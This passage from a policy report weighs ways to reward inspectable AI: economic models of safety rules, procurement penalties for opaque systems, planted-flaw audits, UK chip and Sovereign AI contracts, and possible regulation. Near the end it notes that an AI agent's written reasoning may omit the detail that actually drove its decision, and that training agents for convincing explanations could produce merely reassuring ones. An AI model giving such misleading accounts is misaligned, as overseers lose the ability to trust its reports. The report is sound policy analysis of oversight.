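| A minimum safety level for finished products | Rises if the minimum exceeds what firms already do | Combined profit may rise or fall | Firms may stop using AI if the rule is too strict |
| Audits that hold the provider to a minimum | Total does not fall, and often rises | A moderate minimum can raise combined profit | The provider may leave the market |
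| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall | Firms adopt AI more slowly |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if they go to whichever side is doing the extra training | Profits rise | Taxpayers bear the cost |

None of these measures reduces safety in Tsoy's model, a much more reassuring result than that of Jensen and colleagues. The difference comes mainly from Tsoy's assumptions that extra safety training never makes a product less useful, that the subsidy pays only for safety work, and that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks. It suits wrong advice from a chatbot, which is frequent, visible and expensive for the firm responsible, but not a rare attack on a power grid, where third parties suffer most of the harm.

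Even for everyday failures, the result depends on how the market is modelled. Tsoy notes that in a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, a weak safety rule can reduce investment. The two models treat the cost of safety and bargaining between companies differently, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the real market.

For inspectable methods, the assumption about usefulness matters most. It is roughly right for tools that examine an existing model without changing it, but badly wrong for sparse networks, which need far more computing power to reach the same ability. Paying for a company's better inspection tools might therefore be cheap and effective, while a subsidy to make sparse networks competitive would have to cover nearly the whole cost of a leading system.

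### How do you buy something you can't measure?

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes several ways to reward companies for interpretable AI. In one, federal agencies would count poor understanding of a system as a cost when comparing bids. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $12 million. If the agency adds $3 million to the opaque system's bid for the risks of not understanding it, the more interpretable system wins.

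The $3 million figure is hard to set because nobody can yet rank systems by interpretability. The memo suggests that the US standards agency, NIST, could develop measurements. It would also help if companies disclosed how they use interpretability when testing their models, though according to the memo, disclosure alone would probably not be enough for a ranking. The very different estimates by Cammarata and Hilton show how far apart two measures can be, so an agency could justify almost any penalty by picking the measure it liked.

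Some narrower standards are available, but each would reward something different:

| Possible standard | What it would reward | How a bad system could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons with one clear job | Tidy internal parts | Its parts are clear, but nobody can explain how they produce a false answer |
| Size of the smallest circuit that does a set task | Sparse networks | It is readable on simple tasks and opaque on difficult ones |
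| Share of planted flaws that outsiders find in a fixed time | Tools that help investigators | Its real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones |
| A machine-checked proof of a published specification | Verified software | The specification leaves out the real danger |

A test with deliberately planted flaws looks like the best standard for large models, because it shows whether inspection helps people find problems. Anthropic's teams have already run such exercises. An independent body would have to plant the flaws and keep them secret, since a company that chose its own would be tempted to make them easy to find. That body would also need close access to the model, which companies may refuse unless the contract is large.

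An advance market commitment needs a standard even more than a purchasing preference does, because the government has to specify what it will pay for before anyone has built it. A ministry could do this now for verified software, for example by promising to buy the first login system that comes with a complete proof that it meets an agreed specification and withstands a month of attacks by specialists. It could not make an equally firm promise to buy "an interpretable language model", because people would disagree about which models qualified.

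Tax credits for interpretability research would only partly avoid the problem of ranking systems. A company would just have to show that it spent money on the research, but officials would still have to decide what counts, and companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability research. The memo also proposes a credit for firms that adopt interpretable systems, which would require officials to rank those systems.

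### What Britain's first contracts reward

Britain has used an advance market commitment in AI, though for chips. In the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), DSIT, then the science ministry, promised £150 million for novel chips that run trained models. The government borrowed the idea from its purchases of Covid vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, and required the chips to meet set performance standards. In early December 2026 it awarded £146.8 million to three British firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

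Chips suit this kind of promise because engineers can measure their speed and energy use. The commitment is likely to make today's kind of AI cheaper to run, but measurable targets could also indirectly help a more readable method. DSIT planned to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware for the same public supercomputer. If some of that money went to chips that efficiently handle networks with scattered zeros, it would address one reason sparse networks cost so much, without anyone having to define interpretability. The chips would have to work for training as well as for running finished models.

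The government has a separate scheme for buying AI from start-ups and other small companies. HM Treasury launched the first competitions in August 2026 with £100 million, and the total has since grown to £180 million. Most contracts should be worth £1 million to £3 million. Companies keep the rights to what they develop and do not need a minimum turnover, which removes two common obstacles for small firms.

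The first two contracts reward flexibility and low cost. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to openly available models on British computers over 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

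Neither contract requires a system that is easier to inspect, but Arondite's could weaken lock-in. If the armed forces can change models cheaply, they could later replace an opaque model with a more inspectable one without paying to rebuild everything around it. Doubleword's project relies on models whose weights outsiders can examine, but it will mainly make the leading kind of AI more attractive by lowering its price.

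One of the scheme's four opening competitions is more directly about safety. In *Procurement*, Sovereign AI asks for ways to assess and reduce the risks of particular AI agents in particular settings, through their architecture, monitoring or controls. It prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. A good entry might let a security chief see what an agent is doing and stop it, which would count as degree 1. The competition doesn't require inspectability, so a firm could also win by reducing risk in another way, such as locking an opaque agent out of important systems.

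The two awards come to £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme's budget, so it is too early to judge the scheme as a whole. The next round opens on 7 December, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026). In later competitions, the government could ask for verified components in hospital or grid software, and reward suppliers with access to the engineering information that such work needs. Most new architectures would still be ineligible, because the scheme is for technology beyond early research. A team with a promising but uncompetitive sparse network has nothing to sell to a ministry, and would still need a grant.

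### Should the law require inspectable AI?

Regulation can reach more organizations than purchasing conditions, which apply only to what the government buys. A law can cover every hospital, bank and software company in the country. It could extend the kind of duty that some mortgage lenders already have, for instance by requiring anyone who uses AI to control a power grid to show an independent engineer why the system will stay within safe limits. AI companies would then have a reason to develop inspectable methods, because their customers would need them, just as expensive fuel gave car makers a reason to work on cleaner cars.

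The case for regulation is strongest where accidents, such as blackouts, mostly hurt people outside the companies that create the risk, because a legal requirement makes those companies pay for the inspection.

One objection is that regulation protects large companies. A £2 million audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that sells £10 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that sells £10 million. This is a serious concern for small firms that adapt models for hospitals or banks, but much less so for the developers of leading models, for whom an audit would be a small expense. The state could also pay for small firms' audits, and a start-up that sells its product mainly on being inspectable would benefit from a rule that its opaque competitors struggled to meet.

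Public purchasing can also favour established companies. The Chinese firms that won contracts in areas with many cameras were on average older and better funded than the other winners. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving government data to selected firms could discourage new firms from entering the market.

A badly written rule might also protect the leading method. For example, a law requiring companies to monitor a network's activations would suit today's models and the tools that Anthropic and others have built for them. A system based mainly on explicit rules might be easier to understand but fail the requirement because it has no comparable activations. A law that set a goal, such as finding planted flaws or proving a limit on the system's actions, would leave more room for alternatives.

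The other main objection is that companies would meet the requirement with superficial explanations. A bank could reject a loan using an opaque model, then use a second program to produce a plausible reason. The customer would read that her credit history was too short, even if the main reason was her postcode. The rule would then create work for people who write explanations but would not change the lending model.

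Regulators can catch some of this by testing explanations. If the bank blames a short credit history, an inspector can lengthen the history in the application, change nothing else and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. This works for a loan because the inspector can easily repeat the decision and knows which details to change. An AI agent that has worked for hours on a large program may have considered thousands of details, and its written reasoning may not mention the one that mattered. A law requiring convincing explanations from such agents could even encourage developers to train them to write reassuring ones.

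A broad requirement for the most capable models would therefore take effect before anyone could enforce it. The government would have to either keep these models off the market or accept weak evidence, and commercial pressure would favour the latter. A company could also withhold its product from a small country. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may also regulate too little because they want their own companies to beat foreign ones.

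A narrower law is more realistic. It could begin with uses such as grid controllers and medical devices, where engineers can write at least a partial specification, and set a date several years ahead to give companies time to develop products. In the meantime, the government could require developers of leading models to give outside investigators enough access to run planted-flaw tests and publish the results, without yet setting a pass mark. After a few years of results, purchasing officials could judge much better how heavily to penalize opaque bids.
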